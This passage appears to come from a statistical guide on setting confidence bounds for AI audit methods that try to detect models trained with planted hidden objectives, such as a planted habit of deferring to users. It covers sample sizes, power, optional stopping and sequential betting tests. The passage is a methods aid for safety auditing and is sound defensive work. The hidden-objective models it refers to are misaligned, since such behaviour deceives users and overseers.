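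The Jeffreys bound fails this test despite its good average coverage, because the researchers choose n to suit the claim. They use the smallest trial that can support 90 percent, which puts the highest possible bound at or just above 90 percent. A true rate slightly below 90 percent is then at a low point of the sawtooth coverage curve, where coverage is 95 percent with Clopper-Pearson but only 85 percent with Jeffreys. The Jeffreys average also includes true rates at which coverage is well above 95 percent, but coverage at those rates is irrelevant to whether this particular claim is safe.

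The same problem arises in larger trials that test stronger claims. To support a claim that the detection rate is at least 99 percent, researchers need 191 models with no misses under Jeffreys and 268 under Wilson. An audit with a true rate of 99 percent would pass the Jeffreys test 14.7 percent of the time and the Wilson test 6.8 percent of the time, close to the figures for 90 percent.

The Wilson bound does better here than its reputation suggests. Thulin left it out of his one-sided comparison because earlier work by Tony Cai had found that it performs very poorly. Garthwaite and colleagues show that the coverage of the one-sided upper bound is a little too high when the true rate is near 0 and clearly too low when it is near 100 percent. The pattern reverses for a lower bound, so the serious shortfall occurs at low detection rates. Near 100 percent the average coverage is slightly too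 high, but the 7.2 percent in the table still occurs.

Advice to "use a Bayesian interval" should specify the prior, because supporting a claim of 90 percent with no misses takes 18 planted models under the Jeffreys prior and 28 under the uniform prior. Eighteen models are too few to outweigh the extra probability that the Jeffreys prior gives to rates above 90 percent. The uniform prior, which Bowyer and colleagues used, gives almost the same answer as the exact Clopper-Pearson method. Thulin explains that the Clopper-Pearson lower bound equals the uniform-prior lower bound with one hit removed from the data, so 29 of 29 under Clopper-Pearson gives the same bound as 28 of 28 under the uniform prior. It follows that an audit with a true detection rate of exactly 90 percent passes the uniform-prior test of that claim at most 5.6 percent of the time, even if the plan allows some misses.

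A Bayesian could defend the 18-model test because, under the Jeffreys prior, a perfect score on 18 models gives a 95 percent probability that the detection rate is at least 90 percent. If the true rates of audit methods followed that prior, about 5 percent of the methods that passed would fall short of 90 percent, but nobody has evidence that the true rates follow it. If most methods have true rates somewhat below 90 percent, a larger share of those that pass will fall short. The Clopper-Pearson test limits how often a substandard method passes without assuming anything about how common such methods are, but it does not limit the share of passing methods that are substandard, which also depends on how many good methods researchers test.

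### The mid-p compromise

The mid-p interval lies between the two camps. It uses the same tail equations as Clopper-Pearson but counts only half the probability of the observed result. For the lower bound, the equation is

P(more than k hits) + ½ P(exactly k hits) = 0.05

For 3 hits in 4, this gives a lower bound of 30.9 percent, compared with 24.9 percent for Clopper-Pearson and 34.9 percent for Jeffreys.

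Garthwaite and colleagues proved that, at every true rate, a one-sided mid-p bound has coverage at least as close to the nominal level as any other sensible method that does not add random noise. They also propose a standard between the strict and the average one, which requires coverage to average at least 95 percent between each pair of neighbouring jumps in the coverage curve. Mid-p meets this standard for samples of up to 200, but Wilson and Jeffreys do not. For two-sided 95 percent intervals with 20 trials, they calculated average widths of 33.5 percentage points for mid-p, 36.6 for Clopper-Pearson and 32.5 for Wilson.

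A 95 percent mid-p bound also has a guaranteed minimum coverage of 90 percent. This is because the equation leaves out only half the probability of the observed result, so the full probability of a result at least that good cannot exceed 10 percent. With no misses, the bound is 0.1 to the power 1/n, and researchers need 22 models to support a claim of at least 90 percent detection. An audit with a true detection rate of 90 percent would pass that test 9.8 percent of the time, close to the 10 percent limit.

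Brown and colleagues argued for the Jeffreys interval on the grounds that it resembles the mid-p interval. Thulin found that a key step in their derivation is wrong, although the two intervals are close for most counts. The difference matters when an audit catches every planted model, because one method then needs four more planted models than the other to support the same claim.

### Which interval for which purpose

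The two-sided Wilson interval is a good default for describing the result of a single trial, because researchers can calculate it by hand and do not have to justify a prior. The Jeffreys interval is also reasonable. Whichever they choose, they should name the method and report the count so that readers can compute a different interval. After a perfect score, readers can treat the lower end of a two-sided Wilson interval as a cautious minimum. For 20 of 20, it is 83.9 percent, below the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound of 86.1 percent.

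Wilson intervals also suit a chart that shows many tools, for the reason Dembinski and Schmelling give. To decide whether one tool is better than another, however, researchers need an interval for the difference between the two detection rates. Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing many random values from the posterior distribution of each rate and subtracting one from the other. Suppose one tool catches 15 of 20 planted models and another catches 10 of a different 20. With uniform priors, the probability that the first tool has the higher rate is 94 percent. This is fairly strong evidence that it is better, even though the separate Wilson intervals, 53 to 89 percent and 30 to 70 percent, overlap. The 95 percent interval for the difference still includes zero, however.

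If both tools audit the same planted models, the comparison should use the pairing by counting the models that both tools catch, that only one catches and that neither catches. Models that are hard for one tool are often hard for the other, and pairing removes much of that shared variation. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a Bayesian method that used the pairing generally did better than one that ignored it. Fisher's exact test guarantees coverage for the odds ratio of two independent samples, but like Clopper-Pearson it is conservative in small trials.

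To certify a minimum detection rate, researchers should use the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. Its caution requires more planted models, 11 more than Jeffreys in the 90 percent example, but a false certificate could lead a developer to release a model based on an audit that misses more than it should. Researchers should also commit to a method before they see the result. If an audit catches 20 of 20, the lower bound is 91.0 percent under Jeffreys, 88.1 under Wilson and 86.1 under Clopper-Pearson, so a team that chose afterwards could claim 90 percent sensitivity by picking Jeffreys.

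## The rule of three when no planted model is missed

When an audit catches every planted model, the rule of three is an easy way to approximate the exact lower bound on its detection rate without software. With n planted models, the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n, so the lower bound on the detection rate is about 1 − 3/n. For an audit that catches all 30 of 30 planted models, the lower bound is about 90 percent.

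### Deriving the rule

Write m for the miss rate, which is 1 − p. The audit catches any one model with probability 1 − m, so it catches all n with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect score would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − m) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m. At m = 0.1, for example, it is −0.105. Replacing it with −m and rounding 2.996 to 3 gives

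m ≈ 3/n

*Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (Cook, 2010) derives the rule in the same way. The derivation starts from the one-sided Clopper-Pearson equation for a trial without misses, whose exact solution gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/n) on the detection rate. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that no other popular frequentist method leads to 3/n. In large trials without misses, the Wilson bound on the miss rate is about 2.7/n and the mid-p bound is about 2.3/n.

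### Origin in medicine

Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors in 1983 with an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The article is about "zero numerators", rates such as 0/167 in which the event has not yet happened. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell one of its examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A standard contrast agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8 percent, on the new agent's risk. This is 12 times the known risk of the standard agent, so the clean record does not show that the new agent is safer.

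*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, eight years before the 1983 article. According to the review, regulators now expect drug companies to use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. They concluded that it was premature, or even irresponsible, to call such an operation "the method of choice" based on one series.

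### How accurate the shortcut is

The table compares the rule with the exact lower bound on the detection rate, in percent.

| Planted models, all caught | Rule of three | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25.0 | 47.3 |
| 10 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| 20 | 85.0 | 86.1 |
| 30 | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| 50 | 94.0 | 94.2 |

The rule is always conservative, because both of its approximations raise the upper bound on the miss rate. Replacing −ln(1 − m) with m makes the solution slightly too large, and so does rounding 2.996 up to 3. The rule's lower bound on the detection rate is therefore always below the exact one.

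The rule's lower bound is below the exact one by about 4.5/n². This gap falls below one percentage point at 21 models and below half a point at 30, which fits the advice of Eypasch and colleagues to use the rule for samples above 30. With 10 models the gap is four points, and with three or fewer the rule's lower bound is zero or negative. There is little reason to use the rule in small trials, since the spreadsheet formula =0.05^(1/n) returns the exact bound.

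### Other confidence levels, and trials with misses

The 3 in the rule comes from the 5 percent allowance for error. For a one-sided 99 percent bound, the allowance is 1 percent, and −ln(0.01) is about 4.6, so the upper bound on the miss rate is about 4.6/n. If an audit detects all 30 planted models, the lower bound on its detection rate is then only about 85 percent.

After a trial without misses, the upper end of the two-sided 95 percent interval for the miss rate is about 3.7/n, since −ln(0.025) is about 3.69. The lower end is 0, and the true miss rate cannot be lower than that. *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a help page for GraphPad's statistical software, points out that the interval therefore gives 97.5 percent confidence.

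The bound 3/n is easy to mislabel. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a 2026 medical paper, uses it as the upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval and calls the result conservative. But for nine or more trials, 3/n is below the true two-sided limit, by almost a fifth in large samples.

If the audit misses one or more models, the constant must be larger than 3. When n is large and the miss rate m is small, the number of misses approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of misses, λ = nm. The chance of no misses is e^(−λ), and the chance of at most one miss is e^(−λ)(1 + λ). Setting the second expression to 0.05 gives λ = 4.74, so after one miss the upper bound on the miss rate is about 4.74/n. For any number of misses, the spreadsheet formula =GAMMA.INV(0.95, misses + 1, 1) returns the constant. The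 table shows how well these constants work for 30 planted models.

| Misses in 30 | Upper bound on miss rate | Lower bound on detection rate | Exact lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/n | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 84.2% | 85.1% |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 79.0% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 74.2% | 76.1% |

The first miss lowers the confidence bound on the detection rate by more than five percentage points. The shortcut becomes less accurate with each further miss, though it remains conservative.

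The rule of three does not apply to 3 of 4, because the audit missed a model. Using it anyway would give a lower bound of 1 − 3/4, or 25 percent, which is almost identical to the exact bound of 24.9 percent only by coincidence. The same mistake with 29 of 30 gives 90 percent, five points too high. The constant for one miss doesn't work with four models either, since 4.74/4 is a miss rate of 119 percent, so a trial this small needs the exact calculation.

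### Priors when there are no misses

With the uniform prior, a perfect score gives a 95 percent probability that the detection rate exceeds 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), so the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/(n + 1). Winkler and colleagues credit this Bayesian rule of three to Jovanovic and Levy (1997).

Other priors give quite different results. For each prior, the table lists the detection rate that the audit exceeds with 95 percent posterior probability. The optimistic prior is the one applied earlier to the result of 3 of 4, and the sceptical prior has the same weight but a mean of 50 percent.

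| Prior for the detection rate | After 10 of 10 | After 30 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, Beta(5, 5) | 58.1% | 78.0% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 76.2% | 90.8% |
| Optimistic, Beta(9, 1) | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 82.9% | 93.8% |

When an audit catches all 30 planted models, the Jeffreys prior gives a higher bound than the openly optimistic prior, even though people choose it to avoid favouring any detection rate. The Jeffreys prior is U-shaped, with peaks at 0 and 100 percent. A perfect score removes the peak at 0 but leaves the one at 100 percent, which a single miss would also have removed.

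The choice of prior still affects the bound in larger trials. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, found that the usual uninformative priors distort the bounds most when there are few events, whatever the sample size. In large trials without misses, the Jeffreys bound on the miss rate is about 1.9/n, roughly two thirds of the bound from the uniform prior, and this ratio stays about the same as researchers test more models. Winkler and colleagues varied the prior from uniform towards ever more extreme U-shapes. After 20 trials with no events, the upper bound ranged from 13.3 percent down to values arbitrarily close to zero. They concluded that such priors are not really uninformative when the count is zero.

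They propose a prior based on what people already know. For the new contrast agent, they chose one with a mean equal to the old agent's risk, 0.15 percent, and 95 percent of its probability on risks below 0.75 percent. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper bound is 0.11 percent, far below the 1.8 percent from the rule of three. They also object that the uniform and Jeffreys priors put half their probability on event rates above 50 percent, which is absurd for a serious drug reaction.

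That objection is weaker for audits. The AuditBench investigator missed the planted habit of deferring to users in most of its ordinary-chat runs, so miss rates above 50 percent occur. Audit methods also lack a record as long as the old contrast agent's, from which researchers could take a prior. Browne and Eddings published comments on the paper, and Browne noted that an investigator unwilling to consider a prior will want the ordinary confidence limit. The exact bound therefore remains the better headline figure, and a team that adds a Bayesian bound should also report the bound under a sceptical prior.

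### Using the bound in further calculations

An upper bound that is cautious by itself can mislead when it is used in another formula. Winkler and colleagues took up the subject after co-author Smith's newborn daughter tested positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders. The test had previously given about 13,000 correct negatives and no positives, and the disorder affects about one child in 250,000. With their best estimate of the false-positive rate, 1/14,000, the probability that she had the disorder was about 5 percent. The rule-of-three bound of 3/13,000 reduced this to about 2 percent, making a dangerous condition look less likely.

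The same can happen with an audit that has raised no false alarms on clean models. If a developer uses the upper bound on the false-alarm rate, the audit's warnings will look less credible than they should. Using the upper bound on the miss rate, by contrast, makes a clean audit report less reassuring.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities. Suppose two audit methods each catch 30 of 30 planted models, and their misses are independent. Multiplying their 10 percent upper bounds gives a bound of 1 percent on the chance that both miss a problem. With uniform priors for both miss rates, the 95 percent bound on that chance is only about 0.4 percent. But real audits probably tend to miss the same models, in which case even 1 percent may be too low.

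The rule also does not limit the number of misses in a future trial. If the miss rate is at most 3/n, trials of n planted models will average at most three misses, but a single trial can have more. With a uniform prior and a large n, the chance of at least k misses in a second trial of the same size is about (1/2)^k. The chance of four or more misses is therefore about 6.25 percent, slightly over the 5 percent allowance, while the chance of five or more is about 3 percent. For this reason, Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" for future counts.

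### Zero counts in AI evaluations

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, give a good example of how to report a zero. They built a procedure for finding faults in a simulated decision-making system and checked how often it reported a fault where they had planted none. Of the system's 24 components, 20 produced enough data to evaluate, and the procedure raised no false alarm on any of them. Zhu and Chang report this as a one-sided exact 95 percent upper limit of 0.1391 and say explicitly that it does not mean the procedure has no false positives. The calculation is

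1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 1 − 0.8609 = 0.1391

The rule of three gives 3/20, or 0.15. The events here are false alarms, but the arithmetic is the same for misses.

They had decided in advance to accept a false-alarm rate of up to 20 percent, so the result passed. With a tolerance of 10 percent, it would have failed even with no false alarms. They also counted 54 combinations of a component and a level of demand, again with no false alarms, which gives an upper limit of 5.4 percent. They treat that figure as descriptive and base their claim on the 20 distinct components.

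*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same bound to tests that try to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 independent prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57 percent. A model with a harm rate of 0.1 percent would give no harmful answers on such a test 59 percent of the time. Kaur concludes that a clean result is good evidence about common harms but weak evidence about rare ones. Audit trials are much smaller, so much higher failure rates can go undetected. An audit that misses 5 percent of planted problems would catch 20 of 20 in 36 percent of trials.

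## How many planted models a claim of 90 or 95 percent needs

To support a claim that an audit method detects at least 90 percent of planted problems, researchers need at least 29 planted models, and the method must catch all of them. A claim of 95 percent requires at least 59. Researchers need more models if they allow for misses or want a good method to have a good chance of passing. All the figures below use the exact Clopper-Pearson bound, because the Wilson and Jeffreys bounds require fewer models but let substandard methods pass too often.

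### The smallest trials that can support each claim

A test plan fixes the number of planted models, n, and the largest number of misses allowed. The plan can support a claim of 90 percent if a method with a true detection rate of exactly 90 percent would pass in at most 5 percent of studies. Methods with lower rates would pass even less often.

If the plan allows no misses, a 90 percent method passes with probability 0.9ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent or less gives

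n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) = 2.996 / 0.1054 = 28.4

so the smallest whole number is 29. For a claim of 95 percent, the same calculation is 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59.

If the plan allows one miss, the method can also pass by missing exactly one model, and the miss can fall on any of the n models. The condition for a claim of 90 percent becomes

0.9ⁿ + n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This has no neat solution, but trying values is quick. The left side is 5.24 percent with 45 models and 4.80 percent with 46, so the plan needs 46. For a claim of 95 percent, replace 0.9 with 0.95 and 0.1 with 0.05. The left side is then 5.21 percent with 92 models and just under 5 percent with 93, so the plan needs 93.

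Each further miss adds a binomial term to the sum. The table gives the smallest trial that supports each claim at one-sided 95 percent confidence.

| Misses allowed | Claim of at least 90% | Claim of at least 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 of 29 | 59 of 59 |
| 1 | 45 of 46 | 92 of 93 |
| 2 | 59 of 61 | 122 of 124 |
| 3 | 73 of 76 | 150 of 153 |
| 4 | 85 of 89 | 177 of 181 |

Each additional miss raises the number of planted models needed by 13 to 17 for a claim of 90 percent and by 28 to 34 for a claim of 95 percent. The observed detection rate also has to be well above the claimed rate. For example, an audit that catches 85 of 89 planted models has an observed rate of 95.5 percent but supports a claim of only 90 percent.

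With no misses, an audit needs five planted models to support a detection rate of at least 50 percent, 14 for 80 percent, and 299 for 99 percent. Detecting all 56 models in AuditBench would give a lower bound of 94.8 percent, just short of 95, even if they counted as independent trials.

The required number also depends on the confidence level, which is not always clear in published claims. The next table shows how many models are needed when the method misses none.

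| Standard | Chance that a method exactly at the claimed rate may pass | Claim of 90% | Claim of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided 90% bound | 10% | 22 | 45 |
| One-sided 95% bound | 5% | 29 | 59 |
| Lower end of a two-sided 95% interval | 2.5% | 36 | 72 |

Two teams can therefore both report "95 percent confidence" but disagree about whether detecting 30 of 30 planted models supports a claim of a 90 percent detection rate.

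SciPy can find the required number for any claim and any number of misses.

```python
from scipy.stats import binom

def models_needed(claim, misses, error=0.05):
    n = misses + 1
    while binom.cdf(misses, n, 1 - claim) > error:
        n += 1
    return n

models_needed(0.90, 1)       # 46

# Chance that a method with a true rate of 95 percent passes that test
binom.cdf(1, 46, 1 - 0.95)   # 0.323
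```

### What 3 of 4 would need

A team that has caught 3 of 4 planted models already has one miss. With one miss, a claim of 90 percent requires catching 45 of 46 models, so the method would have to catch all of the remaining 42. A method with a true detection rate of 95 percent would do so 12 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 99 percent would do so 66 percent of the time. For a claim of 95 percent, the method would have to catch all of the next 89 models after the first 4.

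Treating the four models as a pilot and running a separate test on 29 new ones takes fewer models. This is valid because no result from four models could have supported the claim, so the pilot gave a substandard method no extra chance to pass. But the team must decide to exclude the pilot before seeing its result. If the team would have counted a perfect pilot towards the 29 but discards an imperfect one, a method with a 90 percent detection rate passes 6.3 percent of the time.

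The team should still report the pilot. If the new test catches 29 of 29, the pooled result is 32 of 33, which has a lower bound of only 86.4 percent. Readers have good reason to also consider this pooled figure, unless the audit method changed after the pilot, in which case the earlier miss is weak evidence about the new version.

### The chance that a good method passes

Using the required number of planted models limits how often a substandard method passes but does not guarantee that a good one will. The power of the test is the probability that a method with a given true detection rate passes, and it can be calculated with the same binomial formula.

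A method with a true detection rate of 95 percent meets a claim of "at least 90 percent", but it has only a 23 percent chance (0.95²⁹) of catching all 29 planted models and passing the test. The chance is 50 percent at a true rate of about 97.6 percent and 75 percent at a true rate of 99 percent. The table gives the probability of passing each of the 90 percent tests.

| Result needed | True rate 90% | True rate 95% | True rate 98% | True rate 99% |
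|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 of 29 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% | 75% |
| 45 of 46 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% | 92% |
| 59 of 61 | 4.9% | 41% | 88% | 98% |
| 73 of 76 | 4.7% | 47% | 93% | 99% |
| 85 of 89 | 5.0% | 54% | 97% | over 99% |

Researchers often aim for a power of 80 percent. For a true rate of 95 percent, a normal approximation gives the number of models needed:

n ≈ [ (1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) / (0.95 − 0.90) ]² ≈ 183

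The 1.645 comes from the 5 percent allowance for a false pass, and the 0.842 comes from the 80 percent target. The exact binomial calculation gives a test with 179 models that allows up to 11 misses. A 90 percent method passes that test 4.9 percent of the time, and a 95 percent method passes it 81 percent of the time. The best plan that allows only 10 misses uses 167 models and has 78 percent power.

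The number of planted models needed falls quickly as the true detection rate rises. The table gives the smallest plan that supports a claim of 90 percent with at least 80 percent power.

| True detection rate | Result needed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 168 of 179 | 81% |
| 96% | 110 of 116 | 82% |
| 97% | 73 of 76 | 81% |
| 98% | 59 of 61 | 88% |
| 99% | 45 of 46 | 92% |

A claim of 95 percent is harder to establish. A method with a true rate of 99 percent passes the 59-model test only 55 percent of the time. The smallest test it would pass at least 80 percent of the time (87 percent, in fact) uses 124 models and allows two misses. If the true rate is 98 percent, the normal approximation gives about 250 models for an 80 percent chance of passing.

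Researchers do not know the true rate when they choose a plan, so they must guess it from a pilot or from similar methods. A pilot of four models helps little, since detecting 3 of 4 is compatible with every row of the table. A cautious team can pick the lowest true rate at which it would still want the method to pass and plan for that rate.

Failing a test with low power is only weak evidence against a method. A method with a true rate of 95 percent will usually fail the 29-model test, so a failure does not show that the true rate is below 90 percent. Authors can help readers interpret a failure by reporting the test's power. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) reports the power of a different kind of audit, which checks whether a model scores better on the published wording of benchmark questions than on rewrites. Its rule for claiming such an advantage flags a planted advantage of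 ten percentage points in only 5 to 11 percent of audits, so finding nothing under that rule is very weak evidence that there is no advantage.

Some researchers want to estimate the detection rate rather than certify a minimum. They can plan for the width of the two-sided interval instead. Thulin derived a formula for the number of trials at which the Clopper-Pearson interval has an average width of d, given a guess p for the true rate and q = 1 − p:

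n = [ 2z²pq + 2z × √(z²p²q² + dpq) + d ] / d²

For a 95 percent interval ten points wide, the formula gives 158 models if the guessed detection rate is 90 percent and 92 if it is 95 percent. These numbers are typically within four of the exact answer at this confidence level. A wrong guess matters more, because the interval will be wider than planned if the true rate is closer to 50 percent than the guess.

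### The 29-of-29 test in aerospace

Engineers have long used the equivalent of the 29-model test in nondestructive testing, which looks for cracks and other flaws in a part without damaging it, for example with ultrasound or electric currents. Inspectors measure their detection rate on specimens with known flaws, just as audit researchers measure theirs on models with planted hidden objectives.

NASA requires inspections of fracture-critical metal parts in crewed spacecraft to detect flaws with at least 90 percent probability at 95 percent confidence, a standard that engineers write as 90/95. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes the approved ways to show this, including the point estimate method, which requires at least 29 specimens with flaws of a single target size, plus unflawed specimens for counting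 false calls. *Data Points*, a statistics column from the standards organisation ASTM, confirms that detecting 29 out of 29 flaws meets the requirement by the Clopper-Pearson method. Generazio, in *Directed Design of Experiments for Validating Probability of Detection Capability*, traces the acceptance of the 29-of-29 method to work by Yee in 1976 and Rummel in 1982.

AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, a chapter of an online handbook on damage-tolerant design, lists the results that pass with zero to five misses. Its figures match the exact calculation except for three misses, where it gives 72 of 75. A method with a true detection rate of 90 percent would do at least that well 5.04 percent of the time, slightly over the 5 percent limit, so the correct figure is 73 of 76.

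The handbook also criticizes the method because a pass does not distinguish a detection rate just above 90 percent from a far better one. Even an inspection that never misses supports only a 90/95 claim after 29 specimens. The test also covers a single crack size, so it does not show how quickly detection improves as cracks grow. The US Air Force therefore prefers to estimate the whole curve of detection rate against crack size, while NASA has used the fixed-size test to qualify vendors, according to AFGROW. Estimating the curve takes 40 to 60 flaws of varying sizes.

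The test's low power is a practical problem in this field too. Koshti (2017), in *Optimizing Probability of Detection Point Estimate Demonstration*, plans for the "probability of passing demonstration" along with the rate of false calls and the size of the flaws. Larger flaws are easier to find, so using them raises the chance of passing, but a pass then demonstrates less. Audit researchers could make the same trade by planting more obvious objectives, but their claim would then cover only equally obvious objectives.

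Even NASA often finds it difficult to produce 29 flawed specimens. The guidebook by Koshti and colleagues offers a method for smaller sets, with tables that start at ten flaws. The method uses the strength of the inspection signal, which carries more information than a hit or miss, but it relies on an assumption about how signal strengths are distributed. In an AI audit, the auditor's stated probability that a model has a hidden objective could serve as the signal strength. But ten planted models would be too few to check the assumption for the weakest signals, where it matters most.

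### What happens when researchers add models after a miss

In the aerospace test, an inspector who misses one of the 29 flaws may get 17 more to find, according to ASTM. Finding all 17 brings the total to 45 of 46, and the inspector can then claim 90/95 by the Clopper-Pearson method.

That claim is slightly too strong. The Clopper-Pearson bound for 45 of 46 assumes that the number of trials was fixed in advance, a condition that Generazio also lists for using the binomial distribution. Here the total depends on the results, because the test stops at 29 if there are no misses and continues if there is one. An inspector with a true rate of exactly 90 percent can pass in either of two ways:

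- With no miss in the first 29 trials, which has probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 percent.
- With exactly one miss in the first 29 and none in the next 17, which has probability 29 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁸ × 0.9¹⁷, or 2.5 percent.

The total is 7.2 percent. A test fixed at 46 planted models would pass this inspector only 4.8 percent of the time. The difference comes from inspectors who find the first 29 and stop, because about half of those with a true rate of 90 percent would have missed two or more of the next 17 and failed the longer test. At 95 percent confidence, the two-stage test supports a detection rate of about 89 percent rather than 90.

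Suppose an audit team without a fixed plan tests 29 models, extends to 46 if the result does not support a claim of 90 percent, and then to 61, 76 and 89 as needed. At each stage it applies the limit from the first table as though it had planned that number from the start.

| Stages used | Chance that a 90% method has passed by then |
|---|---|
| 29 only | 4.7% |
| 29, 46 | 7.2% |
| 29, 46, 61 | 9.0% |
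| 29, 46, 61, 76 | 10.3% |
| 29, 46, 61, 76, 89 | 11.5% |

Each test in the sequence would be valid by itself, but the false passes add up because the team stops as soon as one test passes. This is called optional stopping. If the team checks after every extra model and can add models without limit, a method with a true rate of exactly 90 percent is certain to pass eventually.

Starting again with new models has the same effect if the team reports only the successful attempt. A method that detects 90 percent of planted models has a 9.2 percent chance of passing the 29-model test at least once in two separate attempts, and a 21 percent chance in five. Generazio recommends that engineers who add specimens to an existing set inspect the whole enlarged set again before they analyse it. This fixes the number of trials in the second analysis, but an inspector who failed the first test still gets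 another chance to pass.

Adding stages is understandably tempting, because it also helps good methods pass. A method with a true rate of 95 percent passes the 29-model test 23 percent of the time, but it passes 48 percent of the time if the test can be extended to 46 and then 61 models. A carefully planned test can offer much of this benefit without the extra false passes.

### Fixed, staged and open-ended plans

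The simplest remedy is to choose n and the number of allowed misses before the first audit, write them down where others can check them, and audit every model. This suits a team that trains all its planted models in one batch. A team using a 46-model plan cannot stop after 29 hits and claim success, but it can stop at the second miss, because it can no longer pass.

A team that trains models as it goes can plan its stages in advance and make each one slightly stricter. For example, it could start with 33 models instead of 29:

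- If the method catches all 33, it passes.
- If it misses exactly one, the team audits 17 more, and the method passes if it catches them all.
- If it misses two or more at any point, it fails.

A method with a 90 percent detection rate passes at the first stage 3.1 percent of the time and at the second stage another 1.9 percent, so it passes just under 5 percent of the time in total. Adding four models to the first stage is therefore enough to fix the aerospace procedure. The plan passes a 95 percent method 32 percent of the time and a 99 percent method 92 percent of the time, which is almost the same as a fixed test that requires 45 detections out of 46. For a 99 percent method, however, the plan uses only about 37 models on average.

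If the team cannot say in advance when it will stop, it needs a test that stays valid however often it looks at the results. One such test works like a series of bets against the idea that the detection rate is only 90 percent. The team starts with a stake of 1 and chooses a higher rate to bet on, such as 99 percent. After each planted model, it multiplies the stake by the probability of the outcome at 99 percent divided by its probability at 90 percent:

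- a hit multiplies the stake by 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1
- a miss multiplies it by 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1

If the true rate is 90 percent, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the team breaks even on average. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The same bound holds if the true rate is below 90 percent, because the bets then lose money on average. The team can therefore check the stake after every model and claim a rate above 90 percent as soon as the stake reaches 20.

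The price is a larger number of models. The table compares fixed plans with bets on true rates of 99 and 95 percent.

| Misses so far | Models needed, fixed plan | Models needed, bet on 99% | Models needed, bet on 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 32 | 56 |
| 1 | 46 | 57 | 70 |
| 2 | 61 | 82 | 84 |
| 3 | 76 | 107 | 97 |
| 4 | 89 | 133 | 111 |

The team must choose the bet before it sees any results, and the best choice depends on the true rate. If that rate is 99 percent, a bet on 99 percent needs a little over 40 models on average and a bet on 95 percent needs about 65. If the true rate is 95 percent, a bet on 95 percent needs about 180 on average, while a bet on 99 percent tends to lose and may never pass. The team can hedge by splitting its stake between the two bets, in which case it needs 37 models if there are no misses.

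The 29-of-29 test is the extreme case of this betting method. A bet on a detection rate of 100 percent multiplies the stake by 1/0.9 after each hit, so the stake passes 20 times its starting value at the 29th model, but a single miss reduces it to zero. No valid test at this confidence level can pass sooner, because an audit with a 90 percent detection rate catches 28 models in a row 5.2 percent of the time, which is above the 5 percent limit.

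Similar bets give a lower bound on the detection rate that the team can update after every model. If the team spreads its stake evenly over all rates from 0 to 100 percent, the bound after n models without a miss is

(0.05 / (n + 1))^(1/n)

In at least 95 percent of studies, this running bound never rises above the true detection rate, however long the study lasts. After an audit catches 29 of 29 planted models, the running bound is 80.2 percent, ten points below the ordinary bound. It reaches 90 percent after 69 models without a miss. A team that knows which claim it wants to test is therefore better off betting on that claim directly.

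Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) develop such tests for AI evaluation in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. The simplest is the bet described above, which they base on a sequential test Abraham Wald published in 1945. Other versions use earlier results to choose the rate to bet on, or divide the stake among possible starting points in case the auditor needs time to find a weakness.

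They study a different problem, how to find groups of inputs on which an AI system performs below a set standard, and they let the auditor choose each new case based on earlier results. In one experiment they simulated a system weaker at chemistry questions, especially the harder ones. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 observations. They also tested the method on a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. Human annotators agreed with that system 88 percent of the time overall but only 58 percent in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

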